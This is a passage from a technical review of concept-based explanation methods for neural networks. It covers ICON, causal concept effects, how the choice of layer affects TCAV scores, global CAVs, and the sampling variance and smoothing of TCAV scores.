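2. Find the weighted sum of activations and the weighted sum of labels that have the highest covariance with each other, a technique called partial least squares. Subtract what each sum explains and repeat, until a new pair adds less than 1% of the total squared covariance.
3. For each pair, explain the activation sum with one label after another, starting with the label that has the largest weight. Each label gets credit only for variance that the earlier ones left unexplained.
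4. Add up each label's credit as a share of the layer's total variance. Whatever is left is the unexplained share.

Suppose the labels for red and triangle have a correlation of 0.6, and the activation sum equals the triangle label. Red alone would explain 36% (0.6²) of the sum's variance. In ICON, triangle comes first and explains all of the variance, so red correctly gets none.

Suppose the activation sum is triangle + 0.9 × red. The two contribute almost equally, but triangle comes first and gets 82% of the credit, and red gets 18%. If the sum were 0.9 × triangle + red, the shares would be reversed. Rane and colleagues acknowledge that the data can't determine which concept should get the shared variance. They adopted this rule to reduce false alarms, but it can also hide a concept that the network uses slightly less than a correlated one.

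They first tested ICON on small images from a simulator, where they could measure each concept's true share by intervening. Only 15 of the 100 concepts influenced the images. They trained 90 networks and compared ICON with seven other methods, using an error measure that runs from 0 to 1. In the two hidden layers they examined, ICON's errors were 0.34 and 0.22, against 0.52 and 0.39 for the best alternative in each. At the output, a standard regression measure was slightly better (0.14 against ICON's 0.15). As the correlation between irrelevant and relevant concepts increased from 0 to 0.6, the irrelevant concepts' importance as measured by a linear probe rose 8- to 12-fold, while their importance as measured by ICON hardly changed. The comparison somewhat favours ICON over probes and CAVs, because the true values were shares of variance, which ICON estimates directly, and the researchers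 had to rescale the other scores.

In the next test, which used skin images, the researchers pasted the circular edge of a microscope lens onto between 0% and 90% of the melanoma images and trained ten VGG16 networks on the resulting images. At the output, ICON's relative importance for the lens rose from about 0% to 43% as the networks relied on it more. The researchers then examined the network trained without the lens, using test images in which the correlation between lens and melanoma rose from 0.30 to 0.94. ICON's score for the lens stayed below 1% in the last two layers. The linear probe's score reached 12%, and the scores from two kinds of CAV stayed high and fluctuated.

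Rane and colleagues assume that the correct answer here is zero, because the network can't have learned to use something absent from its training images. But an unfamiliar black ring could still change a network's output, and pasting the ring onto images and comparing the outputs would show whether it does. The researchers also tested detection on only one set of images, where the correlation between lens and melanoma was 0.30. At a correlation of 0.94, ICON's rule could assign melanoma nearly all the shared credit even in a network that does use the lens, so a low share for the lens at that correlation is weak evidence that the network doesn't use it.

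In two studies of brain scans, the correct attributions were unknown, but the researchers could check ICON's results in other ways. One network predicted binge drinking with 60.0% accuracy, and ICON attributed its output mainly to sex. When the researchers trained a new network on data in which sex and drinking were uncorrelated, accuracy fell to 53.3%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. A second network estimated people's age to within 2.9 years on average. ICON attributed about 77% of the variance in its output to age and less than 1% to a few other concepts, and left about 22% unexplained. A linear probe also ranked employment status, sex and household income highly. In a statistical test, the network's estimates depended on three concepts beyond age, the same three that ICON had ranked highest after age.

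An ICON share in a hidden layer measures what that layer encodes and, unlike a TCAV score, doesn't involve the rest of the network. Rane and colleagues therefore advise following each concept from layer to layer up to the output. The lens, for example, was visible in the early layers of both the clean network and one that relied on the lens, but its share stayed large up to the output only in the second network. They also recommend confirming any suspect concept with a separate test, because ICON only measures correlations.

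### Concepts that never occur apart

In version 3 of Elements, the labels for red and triangle are the same for every object. If y is their common value, and the two concepts shift the activation by r and t, the total shift is

yr + yt = y(r + t)

The data determine only the sum r + t. They would be the same if red's part were r + d and triangle's part were t − d, for any vector d. More images of the same kind can't separate the two parts, so how each method splits the sum depends on its own rules.

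| Method | Result when red and triangle always occur together |
|---|---|
| Separate CAVs | Two nearly identical vectors |
| Projecting one CAV out of the other | Nothing but sampling noise, which scaling to length one then enlarges |
| Joint ridge regression | Half of the shared shift for each concept |
| Orthogonality penalty | If the vectors separate, only the penalty separates them |
| ICON | All the credit for one label, depending on how the software breaks ties |

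A few examples where the concepts don't occur together make the problem solvable in principle, but the estimates remain noisy. In an ordinary joint regression, a correlation of ρ between two labels multiplies the variance of each estimate by 1/(1 − ρ²), which is about 10 when ρ is 0.95 and 50 when ρ is 0.99.

Changing the input gets around this, because the analyst can show the network a red square even if the dataset has none. Goyal and colleagues define the causal concept effect (CaCE) as

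CaCE = E[f(x) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(x) | do(C = 0)]

where f(x) is the network's output, E is the average over images, and "do" means setting the concept C while leaving everything else as it was. Without "do", the formula would merely compare images that happen to have the concept with images that don't. For the network trained on the 60/40 bars, that comparison gives 0.21, although repainting has no effect.

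*Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) contrasts the causal measure CaCE with TCAV, which it describes as capturing only an association. That description is a little too harsh, because the gradient does show how the output responds to a step along the CAV. The analyst relies on an association only in assuming that this step represents red. CaCE needs no such assumption because it doesn't use a vector.

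It can be hard to change one concept in an image without changing others. Repainting a bar is easy, but replacing a male doctor in a photograph with a female one in the same clothes and position requires a generative model. Such a model also learns from images in which concepts occur together, and Goyal and colleagues warn that it might add cars when asked for bicycles. When they generated pairs of bar images from scratch, differing only in colour, their estimates were close to the true values. For the network trained on the 99/50 bars, the estimate was 0.44 and the true value was 0.39. When they had the model change the colour in real images instead, the estimate for the same network was only 0.04.

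Newer image generators make more realistic edits, but realism can make it harder to separate concepts that occur together. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) presents a generator that switches single concepts on and off while "respecting feature correlations". If adding a necktie also makes a beard more likely, the edit brings back the overlap that the analyst wanted to remove.

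When concepts exclude each other, the effect of one alone has no clear meaning. Making a blue square red, for example, also removes its blueness. Goyal and colleagues therefore also define the effect of replacing one value with another, such as blue with red.

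## Which layer is tested

An image classifier can have dozens of layers, and an analyst can compute a CAV for "striped" at nearly any of them. Even with the same pictures and the same kind of linear classifier, each layer gives its own vector and TCAV score, and the scores can support different conclusions.

Some variation is natural because layers represent different things. Early layers of an image network respond mostly to edges, colours and textures, and later ones to objects and their parts. Nicolson and colleagues showed this with DeepDream, a technique that starts from random noise and gradually changes the image to fit a CAV as closely as possible. For the concept "car", CAVs from earlier layers of a ResNet-50 produced box-like shapes, and those from later layers produced recognisable sections of cars.

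Concept vectors also drift across layers in language models. Each layer adds its output to the same fixed-length list of numbers, so vectors from different layers can be compared directly. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) reports a cosine similarity of 0.88–0.90 between a mathematical concept's vectors at adjacent layers, which fades over 10 or 11 layers. Pseudo-concepts drifted at the same rate, so the drift seems to come from the network rather than the concepts.

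### How analysts pick a layer

Many analysts pick one layer and give little reason for choosing it. *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* (2020), for example, assumes that the last layer is the most suitable. Nicolson and colleagues reviewed papers that use CAVs in medical imaging and computer vision and found that almost none had checked whether the layer affected the results. The few that had did so by computing CAVs at several layers.

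A common rule of thumb, which Pahde and colleagues also give, is to use earlier layers for simple concepts and later ones for abstract concepts. Similarly, *Evaluating the Stability of Semantic Concept Representations in CNNs for Robust Explainability* (2023) leaves out shallow layers because its concepts are shapes and body parts.

In *Concept Gradient*, Bai, Ravikumar and colleagues (2022) propose a more precise rule, which is to use the latest layer from which the concept can still be predicted well. They reason that a network keeps what its task needs and discards other information as it goes, so a concept classifier at an early layer may rely on information that the network later discards. To find the right layer, they retrain a copy of the network to predict concepts, first adjusting only its last layer and then one more layer at a time, until accuracy stops improving.

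They tested the rule on bird photographs, using a nonlinear concept model in place of a CAV. The method ranked 112 attributes by importance for each picture, and they counted how many of the attributes present ranked near the top. Results were generally best at the layer where accuracy levelled off. With ordinary CAVs, accuracy never levelled off, and both accuracy and the ranking were best at the final layer. But a method scores well on this test by finding the attributes a bird has, and a network may not use all of them. Nicolson and colleagues excluded the final layer because a single CAV's TCAV score there can only be 0 or 1.

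### When two vectors have the same effect

To say whether two layers disagree, one needs a definition of agreement. Nicolson and colleagues call two CAVs consistent if adding the first at the earlier layer has the same effect as adding the second at the later one. Let f be the part of the network between the two layers, and v₁ and v₂ the two CAVs. The condition is

f(a + v₁) = f(a) + v₂ for every activation a

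Few functions satisfy it, as a short argument shows:

1. Choose a matrix M that turns v₁ into v₂, so that Mv₁ = v₂. One always exists, because v₁ is not zero.
2. Let g(a) = f(a) − Ma, which is what remains of f without this linear part.
3. Take one step along v₁. Then g(a + v₁) = f(a + v₁) − Ma − Mv₁ = f(a) + v₂ − Ma − v₂ = g(a).

The remainder g therefore repeats with every step of v₁, the CAV. So f must be a linear map plus a function that repeats with the same period. That function can be a constant, so affine functions qualify. Nicolson and colleagues reached the same result through derivatives. They think it unlikely that a network would contain a non-constant periodic function whose period happens to match a CAV.

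Common network components do not meet the condition. A rectified linear unit (ReLU) replaces negative numbers with zero. If the step adds 1 to its input, the output rises by 1 when the input is 3 but does not change when the input is −5, so no single v₂ fits both cases. A sigmoid's output always lies between 0 and 1. Under the condition, repeated steps would each raise that output by the same amount and eventually take it out of that range.

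The phrase "every activation" matters because, if all realistic inputs keep each ReLU on the same side of zero, f is affine for those inputs and consistent vectors exist. Only measurement can show how far real networks depart from this.

### What agreement between scores requires

TCAV doesn't need the two vectors to have identical effects. It uses only the sign of the output's response to a tiny step. Let h₁ and h₂ be the parts of the network after the earlier and the later layer, so that h₁(a) = h₂(f(a)). By the chain rule,

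∇h₁(a) · v₁ = ∇h₂(f(a)) · Jv₁

J is the Jacobian of f at that input, a table of how fast each number in the later layer changes with each number in the earlier one. If everything the output depends on passes through the later layer, the sensitivity to v₁ at the earlier layer equals the sensitivity to Jv₁ at the later layer.

Suppose Jv₁ is (2, 1) for one picture and (0.5, 3) for another, the later CAV is (1, 1), and the gradient at the later layer is (1, 0.5) for both pictures. The sensitivities are then 2.5 and 2 at the earlier layer, and 1.5 for both pictures at the later layer. All of them are positive, so both layers have a TCAV score of 1, even though Jv₁ doesn't equal the later CAV for either picture. Nicolson and colleagues' condition is therefore stricter than is necessary for the TCAV scores to match.

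Consistent concept vectors at two layers can still get different TCAV scores, because consistency is defined for a step of fixed length, while TCAV measures the effect of an infinitesimal one. For example, if the function from the earlier layer to the later one is f(a) = a + sin(2πa)/π on single numbers, a step of 1 always raises f by exactly 1, so v₁ = v₂ = 1 is a consistent pair. But f slopes downwards for a third of each cycle. If the class output is f and the inputs are evenly spread, the TCAV score is 1 at the later layer and about 0.67 at the earlier one.

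By the chain rule, a network can't respond positively to a change at one layer and negatively to the same change at the next. If its responses to v₁ and v₂ have opposite signs for many inputs, the two vectors must describe different changes, even though they share a label. The opposite signs don't show that the network first uses stripes as evidence for a class and then as evidence against it.

The linear classifier can cause such a difference by itself. If f is a linear map with matrix M, the later pattern CAV is exactly M times the earlier one, because a pattern CAV is a difference of means. This generally isn't true of a filter CAV unless M only rotates or reflects the activations. In the earlier example with two activations, multiplying one of them by ten changed the filter's sensitivity from 1 to −0.98. If that multiplication were the only change between two layers, the filter's score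 would fall from 1 to 0.

Comparing the sizes of sensitivities is even riskier. Bai and colleagues give an invented network with the output 0.1x₀ + x₁, in which the second concept matters ten times as much as the first. A hidden layer shrinks x₀ a hundredfold and the next layer restores it. At the hidden layer, CAVs of length one give sensitivities of 10 and 1, which reverses the ranking. The signs of the sensitivities stay the same, so the TCAV scores don't change. Bai and colleagues found that such scaling made little difference in the trained networks they tested.

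### How much real layers disagree

Nicolson and colleagues measured the distance between the two sides of their condition,

consistency error = |f(a₁ + v₁) − (a₂ + v₂)|

where a₁ and a₂ are one input's activations at the two layers. They scaled both steps to about 1% of the typical activation length, to keep the activations realistic. For "striped" in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, they kept the earlier CAV and tried several vectors at the later layer:

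- Ordinary "striped" CAVs had an error above zero, but a smaller one than random directions or CAVs trained on two random sets.
- A vector optimised to minimise the error did better than the ordinary CAVs, but its error was still above zero.
- The "projected" vector f(v₁), which comes from feeding the CAV itself through the intervening layers, also had a nonzero error.

The optimised vector is the most informative of these. Its remaining error suggests that the same step at the earlier layer affects different inputs differently, which no single later vector can reproduce. The researchers also varied the length of the later step, and the minimum error hardly changed. The projected vector is a weaker test. If f(a) = Ma + b, the correct later vector is Mv₁, but the projected vector, f(v₁), is Mv₁ + b, so this comparison can fail even where a perfectly consistent vector exists.

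*Concept Boundary Vectors* found that the error in a vision transformer peaked at layers 5 and 6, then fell to its minimum in later layers. This suggests a problem in the middle layers, though the peak may be at a different depth in other architectures.

The scores sometimes conflicted between layers. In Elements, the synthetic dataset of coloured shapes, "cross" counted towards the class "solid red squares" at one layer and against it at the next. Linear classifiers recognised the shapes with over 93% accuracy at each layer tested, so difficulty detecting the shapes doesn't explain the conflict. The negative score is easier to believe, since a red square turned into a cross no longer belongs to the class. With a network that analyses skin images or X-rays, an analyst often has no such reason to prefer one layer's score.

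In the ImageNet network, "striped" counted towards both "tiger" and "leopard" at layer 4.1, the latest layer tested, while earlier layers showed no sensitivity. Accuracy was above 96% at every layer tested. Leopards have spots, so the vector at layer 4.1 may partly represent patterned fur. An analyst who tested only a late layer, as is usually advised, would have reported that stripes count towards "leopard".

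To find out how common such conflicts are, Nicolson and colleagues defined a layer consistency score. If p is the share of layers whose TCAV score lies above the baseline from random CAVs, counting only layers with a significant result, then

layer consistency = |2p − 1|

The value is 1 if all these layers fall on the same side of the baseline and 0 if they split evenly. With eight layers, a six-to-two split gives 0.5.

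| | Elements | ImageNet, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Combinations of class and concept | 690 | 96 |
| Mean layer consistency | 0.841 | 0.868 |
| Complete disagreement (0) | 5.5% | 2.1% |
| 0.5 or lower | 23% | 14% |

Rane and colleagues write that adjacent layers "often" give inconsistent importance scores. These figures support the milder claim that most combinations largely agree but a substantial minority don't. If a coin toss decided which side of the baseline each of eight layers fell on, the mean would be only 0.27.

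However, the measure depends on how many layers are significant. Random outcomes would score 0.5 on average with two significant layers, and a single significant layer always scores 1. A concept that is significant at one layer and has no detectable effect at seven others therefore counts as fully consistent. The pattern for "striped" and "tiger" is much like this, so the figures probably understate how often the choice of layer would change an analyst's report.

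### The last layers as a substitute

Aslam and colleagues compared TCAV scores at the penultimate layer with those at earlier layers. They measured agreement as one minus the absolute difference between two scores, averaged over concepts. In most of their tests, agreement exceeded 0.75 for several layers before the penultimate one, and they propose testing only the penultimate layer instead of the last five to reduce computation.

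Part of the disagreement between layers came from the classifier used to compute the CAV. The concept "necktie" was tested at five successive layers of a DenseNet trained to tell blond from non-blond hair. For the non-blond class, CAVs from support vector machines gave average scores of 0.94, 0.99, 0.52, 0.45 and 1.00, while pattern CAVs gave 1.00 at every layer. This fits the argument that a classifier's filters can change meaning from layer to layer even when the shift caused by the concept does not.

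Pattern CAVs didn't always help. For stripes in ImageNet animals, their agreement with the penultimate layer of a ResNet-50 fell from 1.00 at the nearest layer to 0.66, 0.63, 0.35 and 0.24 further back. Agreement declined less with support vector machines, from 0.95 to 0.44. In a DenseNet trained on faces, pattern CAVs agreed only 0.20 at the layer right before the substitute layer. Values this low mean that the two layers usually give opposite conclusions. Using the substitute layer saves computing time where agreement is known to be high, but measuring agreement requires testing the other layers at least once.

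### One vector for all layers

Another response is to merge the layers. He, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *GCAV*, construct a "global" concept activation vector from the CAVs of many layers, in three stages:

1. **Compression.** CAVs from different layers have different lengths. For each layer, a small network called an autoencoder learns to compress CAVs to a common length and to reconstruct them.
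2. **Alignment.** A further network moves the compressed vectors for one concept closer together across layers and away from vectors trained on random pictures. A penalty keeps them from straying too far from their original content.
3. **Fusion.** An attention module, which learns how much weight to give each layer, combines the aligned vectors into one.

Each layer's autoencoder turns the global vector back into a vector for that layer, and the TCAV formula uses this vector in place of the ordinary CAV. Each layer still has its own score, but the scores vary less between layers.

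The researchers tested this on three ImageNet networks, with 50 pictures per concept and ten random negative sets. The table gives the mean score across layers for the class "zebra", with the standard deviation across layers in brackets.

| Network | Concept | Ordinary CAVs | Global CAV |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogleNet | Striped | 0.783 (0.185) | 0.699 (0.042) |
| GoogleNet | Zigzagged | 0.647 (0.232) | 0.503 (0.027) |
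| GoogleNet | Dotted | 0.463 (0.218) | 0.373 (0.019) |
| ResNet50V2 | Striped | 0.593 (0.073) | 0.597 (0.050) |
| ResNet50V2 | Zigzagged | 0.578 (0.051) | 0.597 (0.049) |
| ResNet50V2 | Dotted | 0.470 (0.063) | 0.479 (0.046) |
| MobileNetV2 | Striped | 0.601 (0.145) | 0.600 (0.017) |
| MobileNetV2 | Zigzagged | 0.618 (0.095) | 0.628 (0.031) |
| MobileNetV2 | Dotted | 0.484 (0.130) | 0.408 (0.021) |

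The spread falls in every row, most sharply in GoogleNet, where the result also looks more sensible, with stripes well ahead of the other patterns. But stripes and zigzags tie in ResNet50V2, and zigzags are slightly ahead in MobileNetV2. Ordinary CAVs gave much the same ranking in MobileNetV2, but with a spread wide enough to make a reader doubt it. The ranking is still doubtful with the global vector, but the smaller spread gives readers much less reason to suspect it.

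A lower spread is also what the method trains for. The fusion stage minimises

3 × (variance of the TCAV scores across layers) + 1 × (departure from the aligned CAVs)

so a drop in variance shows mainly that the training worked. The first term alone would be satisfied by vectors that score 0.5 everywhere. When the researchers removed the penalties for departing from the original vectors, the scores did collapse to about 0.5 at every layer. When they instead gave the two terms equal weight, the standard deviation for "striped" in GoogleNet was 0.172, hardly below the 0.185 of ordinary CAVs. Much of the stability in that case depends on a weight that the researchers chose.

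By the chain rule, vectors that stand for the same change at every layer have equal sensitivities and therefore equal scores. But equal scores don't show that the vectors stand for the right change, or even for the same one. An analyst could take a random vector v₁ at an early layer, compute Jv₁ for each picture at all later layers, and get perfect agreement without any training, yet that agreement wouldn't be evidence that the vectors represent stripes.

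He and colleagues offer some evidence beyond the variance. In their maps of where each concept appears in a picture, the ordinary CAVs for "striped" also highlighted parts of the sky, while the global vector highlighted mainly the zebra. The global vector was also less sensitive to a deliberate attack on the concept pictures. The maps are encouraging, but they cover only three concepts and show where a vector responds, not how much the network relies on it. A stronger test would use networks with a known dependence on a concept and check whether the global score comes closer to that dependence than a plain average over layers does.

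Layers can also be linked without forcing their scores to agree. For language models, *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* fits a linear map between two layers using 75% of the concepts, then uses it to predict the remaining concepts' vectors in the later layer. For layers four apart, the predicted vectors had cosine similarities of 0.79–0.91 with the actual ones, compared with 0.58–0.79 when the earlier layer's vectors were used unchanged. Because the held-out concepts weren't used to fit the map, this is evidence that the layers encode them in related ways. However, all layers processed the same texts, so shared sampling noise may have inflated the result.

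### Reporting several layers

Nicolson and colleagues recommend computing CAVs at several layers and publishing all the scores, so that readers can see when the layers disagree. In their melanoma network, for example, testing a single layer would have hidden the conflicting results for rulers.

Agreement across layers is weaker evidence than it seems, because the vectors for every layer are trained on the same concept pictures, and a flaw in those pictures can affect them all in the same way. The untrustworthy scores for medical concepts in that network were also fairly consistent across layers.

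Kim and colleagues found that a race concept had a stronger signal for "ping-pong ball" in layers closer to the output, while stripes already influenced "zebra" in earlier layers. They describe scores near the output as representing a more direct influence on the prediction, but a rising score may also partly reflect a vector that captures the concept better, since abstract concepts are easier to classify in higher layers.

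The analyst should fix the range of layers before looking at any scores, because otherwise it is easy to pick a layer that gives the expected answer. The range should exclude layers where a linear classifier can't recognise the concept in new pictures; Nicolson and colleagues required at least 90% accuracy. A layer followed only by affine operations can stay in if the analyst reports the sensitivity itself. The analyst should publish the accuracy and significance at every layer tested, with a correction for the number of tests.

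If two layers still disagree, the first check is to try a pattern CAV at both, in case the classifier caused the difference. The second is to compute Jv₁ for a sample of the class's pictures and compare it with the later CAV. A low cosine similarity means the two vectors describe different changes. If the similarity is high, the scores may differ because many pictures have sensitivities close to zero.

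Using matched pictures can make the choice of layer matter much less. An analyst can add stripes to a picture and record how the activation changes at every layer. Because all of these changes come from the same edit, the chain rule gives nearly the same sensitivity at each layer when the edit is small.

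## Random sampling and retraining

Even when the concept pictures, the source of the negatives, the classifier and the layer are fixed, the score can still vary for two reasons. First, the negatives are sampled at random, and another 300 photographs give a slightly different CAV for the same network. Second, the network's own training starts from random weights and takes the training data in random order, so a second training run produces a network with different activations and gradients.

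Suppose an analyst picks one trained network and averages its TCAV scores over s runs, each with fresh negatives. The variance of that average has two parts:

variance = (variance between networks) + (variance within a network) / s

More runs reduce only the second part.

### How fast the vector settles

The theory from Wenkmann and Garreau concerns the draw of negatives. They hold a set of n concept examples fixed and let the number N of random negatives grow, because concept pictures are scarce and random photographs are not. Their classifier is logistic regression with a penalty (λ/2)|β|² on its weights, and the weights β_N are the CAV. They prove that

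√N (β_N − β_∞) → Normal(0, Σ)

As the number of negative examples N grows, the CAV approaches a limit β_∞. Its remaining error follows a bell curve in every direction, with a typical size that shrinks as 1/√N. Under one further technical condition, the variance of the CAV, defined as the sum of the variances of its entries, therefore shrinks as 1/N. The variance of each input's concept sensitivity falls at the same rate, because the sensitivity is a dot product with the CAV.

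The theorem rests on four assumptions. Two are that the weights and the suitably scaled intercept converge, so the theorem gives the speed of convergence but doesn't prove that it happens. The third is that extreme activations are not too frequent among the random inputs. The fourth, "surrounded mean", requires that in every direction from the mean concept activation, some share of the random inputs lies further out. It fails if one channel responds to stripes and is zero for every random photograph, since no random photograph then lies beyond the concept mean along that channel. Wenkmann and Garreau illustrate this assumption with a two-dimensional projection of activations from a small income model and publish code to check it. In a layer with thousands of dimensions, the assumption is much stronger than a two-dimensional projection can show.

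Their equations also determine where the CAV settles. With unlimited negatives, the limit depends on the concept pictures only through their number n and their mean activation x̄. If the random activations are Gaussian with mean μ_N and covariance matrix C, solving the equations gives

β_∞ = (C + (λ/n) I)⁻¹ (x̄ − μ_N)

This is the ridge formula from the discussion of classifier weights, with a penalty of λ/n. The CAV therefore converges to a filter CAV. If the filter CAV points away from the concept's true direction, adding more negatives only makes the estimate of that wrong direction more precise.

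### Images, tables and text

Wenkmann and Garreau trained 50 CAVs for each N between 10 and 300, drawing new negatives for each CAV, and measured how much the CAVs varied. They repeated this ten times per setting.

| Data | Models | Concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Images | ResNet-50, GoogLeNet, MobileNetV3, a vision transformer | Striped, zigzagged, dotted |
| Tabular | A small network that predicts incomes above $50,000 | Male, female |
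| Text | A BERT sentiment classifier, SmolLM2-1.7B | Positive, negative and neutral adjectives |
| Images with text | CLIP, LLaVA-1.5 | Striped, zigzagged, dotted |

They report that the variance falls approximately as 1/N in all of them. The curves they fitted to the measurements, of the form a/N + b, allow a closer look. If the variance really fell as 1/N, b would be zero, and going from 10 to 300 negatives would remove 97% of the variance. These are the fits for one middle layer of ResNet-50:

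| Method | Fitted variance | At N = 10 | At N = 300 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 7.24/N + 0.011 | 0.73 | 0.035 | 95% |
| Logistic regression | 7.71/N + 0.100 | 0.87 | 0.13 | 86% |
| Support vector machine | 3.01/N + 0.488 | 0.79 | 0.50 | 37% |

The difference of means behaves as predicted. The support vector machine, the default in the original TCAV software, gains little from extra negatives over this range, possibly because the software trains it in many small steps on randomly ordered examples and the theorem ignores noise from training. The theorem also holds for very large N, and 300 negatives may not be enough for a layer of this size.

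Other settings also affect the variance. In tests on the income model, a stronger penalty made the CAVs steadier, and dividing each activation by its maximum made the concept sensitivities more variable. The starting point of the classifier's training hardly mattered. For a stable vector, Wenkmann and Garreau recommend the difference of means with as many negatives as the budget allows. This method is also about 46 times faster to compute than logistic regression.

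### Why the score can stay noisy

A steadier vector should give a steadier TCAV score. But in many of the experiments, the variance of the score fell at first and then levelled off. Wenkmann and Garreau attribute this to borderline inputs, whose sensitivities are close to zero. For an input with gradient g, the sensitivity is approximately

S ≈ g · β_∞ + e/√N

where e is random with a mean of zero. Three cases follow.

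| Input | Sign of the sensitivity | Effect on the TCAV score |
|---|---|---|
| g · β_∞ is not zero | Settles once N is large enough | No variance in the long run |
| g is not zero but is at right angles to β_∞ | Positive in half the runs, for any N | Variance that never disappears |
| g is zero | Never positive, because S is exactly zero | A lower score, by the same amount in every run |

The last two cases are easy to confuse because the sensitivity is near zero in both, but they cause opposite problems. Zero gradients can occur when an analyst uses the class probability instead of the logit and the network is so confident that the computer rounds the gradient to zero. If this happens for 30% of the zebra pictures, no concept can score above 0.7. Repeating the analysis would not reveal the error, because these pictures add no variance. Inputs whose gradients are at right angles to the limit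 make the score vary from run to run without pushing it consistently up or down.

An input's gradient is rarely at an exact right angle to the limiting CAV, but a nearly right angle can have the same effect in practice. Suppose the sensitivity to the limiting CAV is only 0.01σ, where σ is the standard deviation of e. The measured sensitivity then has the wrong sign in 46% of runs with 100 negatives, 43% with 300, 16% with 10,000 and less than 0.1% with 100,000. Between 10 and 300 negatives, the sign is nearly random. The variance can plateau permanently only if a fixed share of inputs have gradients at exact right angles to the limiting CAV. This is most plausible after the last nonlinear layer, where every input has the same gradient. At other layers, the variance should eventually start falling again.

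Using more zebra pictures doesn't necessarily make the score more stable either. If 20% of the pictures are borderline and have similar gradients, their directional derivatives all change sign together, and the score has a standard deviation of 0.1 however many pictures there are. If they changed sign independently, the standard deviation with 100 pictures would be 0.02.

The fitted curves suggest that the plateau may also occur because the CAV itself does not converge. In a later layer of the BERT sentiment model, the score's standard deviation at N = 300 is about 0.15 with logistic regression. With the difference of means it is only 0.04, and the fitted plateau is practically zero. Adding more negatives also did not remove all the variance in that layer's logistic regression vectors. The worst cases are in the income model, where the score for "male" in the first hidden layer still has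 a standard deviation of about 0.32 at N = 300 with a support vector machine, so one run could easily give 0.2 and the next 0.8.

### Replacing the sign count

In *α-TCAV*, Schnoor and colleagues replace the ordinary score's jump from 0 to 1 at zero sensitivity with a smooth curve, Φ(αS), where S is the sensitivity. Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at zero. With a very large α, the result is the ordinary sign count, except that a sensitivity of exactly zero counts as half, so inputs with zero gradients no longer lower the score as if they were negative. A small α moves every input's contribution towards 0.5.

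To compare the options, Schnoor and colleagues model the sensitivity of a single input as

S ~ Normal(μ, σ²/N)

Here μ is the sensitivity that unlimited data would give, and N is the number of examples used for the CAV. The sign count is positive with probability p = Φ(√N μ/σ), and its variance is p(1 − p).

With a weak positive effect, μ = 0.1σ, a CAV trained on 100 examples gives a positive sign with probability p = Φ(0.1 × √100) = Φ(1) = 0.84, and the variance is 0.84 × 0.16 = 0.13. Multi-run TCAV instead averages the results of several CAVs. If the same examples are split into five batches of 20, with one CAV trained on each, every CAV gives a positive sign with probability Φ(0.1 × √20) = 0.67, so the average has mean 0.67 and variance 0.67 × 0.33 / 5 = 0.044. Splitting cuts the variance by two thirds, but it also moves the mean closer to 0.5, because a CAV trained on fewer examples gives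 the wrong sign more often.

For a neutral concept, μ is zero and p is 0.5. The variance of the sign count is then 0.25 for any N, the largest variance possible for a number between 0 and 1.

Schnoor and colleagues recommend two settings for α.

- **Calibrated:** α† = √N/σ. The result is the probability that μ is positive given the measured sensitivity, for someone who had no prior opinion about μ. A sensitivity one standard error above zero counts as 0.84, where the sign count would give 1.
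- **Matched to s batches:** α* = √(N/(s − 1))/σ. The result has the same mean as multi-run TCAV with s batches, and its variance is never larger.

The matched setting can't do worse than multi-run TCAV because it removes the variance that comes from relying on one arbitrary division of the examples into batches. Given the CAV from all the examples, the batch CAVs scatter around it predictably, so the average over all possible outcomes can be calculated directly. The guarantee is exact for a difference of means with Gaussian activations, equal batches and a known covariance. In practice, the analyst has to estimate the covariance.

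The following table applies the formulas to the example with 100 examples and s = 5.

| Score | Mean, μ = 0.1σ | Variance, μ = 0.1σ | Variance, neutral concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign count, one CAV | 0.84 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| Sign count, five batches | 0.67 | 0.044 | 0.050 |
| Smooth, matched (α*) | 0.67 | 0.027 | 0.032 |
| Smooth, calibrated (α†) | 0.76 | 0.056 | 0.083 |

The values in the last column don't depend on N. Both settings make the curve steeper as N grows, so they lower the plateau for a neutral concept but don't remove it. With a fixed α, the variance would vanish, but the score would approach Φ(αμ), which depends on the scale of the activations and on an arbitrary choice of α.

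The noise σ differs from input to input, so the analyst needs a separate estimate for each. This is simple if the CAV is a difference of means. For one zebra picture, multiply every example's activation by the picture's gradient (a dot product). The sensitivity S is the difference between the average results for the two sets, and its squared standard error is

τ² = (variance among the concept examples) / M + (variance among the negatives) / N

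where M is the number of concept examples and N counts only the negatives. The calibrated value for that picture is Φ(S/τ), and the class score is the average over all the zebra pictures.

### What smoothing changed for the birds

Schnoor and colleagues compared these four scores in their experiment with bird photographs, using five batches for multi-run TCAV. As the samples grew, the variance of the CAV fell roughly as 1/N, while the variance of the class scores generally fell more slowly. The matched smooth score varied least and the sign count from one CAV varied most, as the theory predicts.

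They also checked calibration. If the values are calibrated, about 80% of inputs with a value of 0.8 should have a positive sensitivity along a reference CAV computed from separate data. They summarised the errors with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the value and the reference sign (1 or 0). Lower is better, and always answering 0.5 would give 0.25. The calibrated setting did best when the reference was the pooled contrast between birds with and without the attribute. The more cautious matched setting was generally better when the reference was the species-balanced contrast. The CAVs were still pooled in that case, so some signs were wrong for reasons unrelated to sampling, and confident values have larger errors when the sign is wrong.

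The Brier scores cover only inputs whose reference sign was clear. This restriction is reasonable because an uncertain sign is a poor standard, but it excludes the inputs closest to zero, where smoothing changes the values most.

Smoothing hardly changed the ranking of the attributes. The matched score had a rank correlation close to 1 with multi-run TCAV, as did the calibrated score with the ordinary score. The smooth version adds little for an analyst who only wants to know which of several clearly separated concepts scores highest. It is more useful to someone who reads a single score as a measure of confidence.

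### Many small runs or one large one

The two teams give opposite advice to an analyst with a fixed number of examples. Wenkmann and Garreau recommend several independent runs with a modest number of negatives each. In one experiment, dividing 2,000 random images among more runs made the average score steadier. Schnoor and colleagues recommend computing one CAV from all the data and smoothing the score.

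Wenkmann and Garreau want the published score to vary as little as possible, and by that standard alone, more batches are always better. Schnoor and colleagues also consider how far the score is from the right answer, which in their model is 1 if μ is positive and 0 if it is negative. Splitting the 100 examples above into 25 batches of four would reduce the variance to about 0.01, but it would also lower the mean to 0.58, making a weak positive effect look like almost none.

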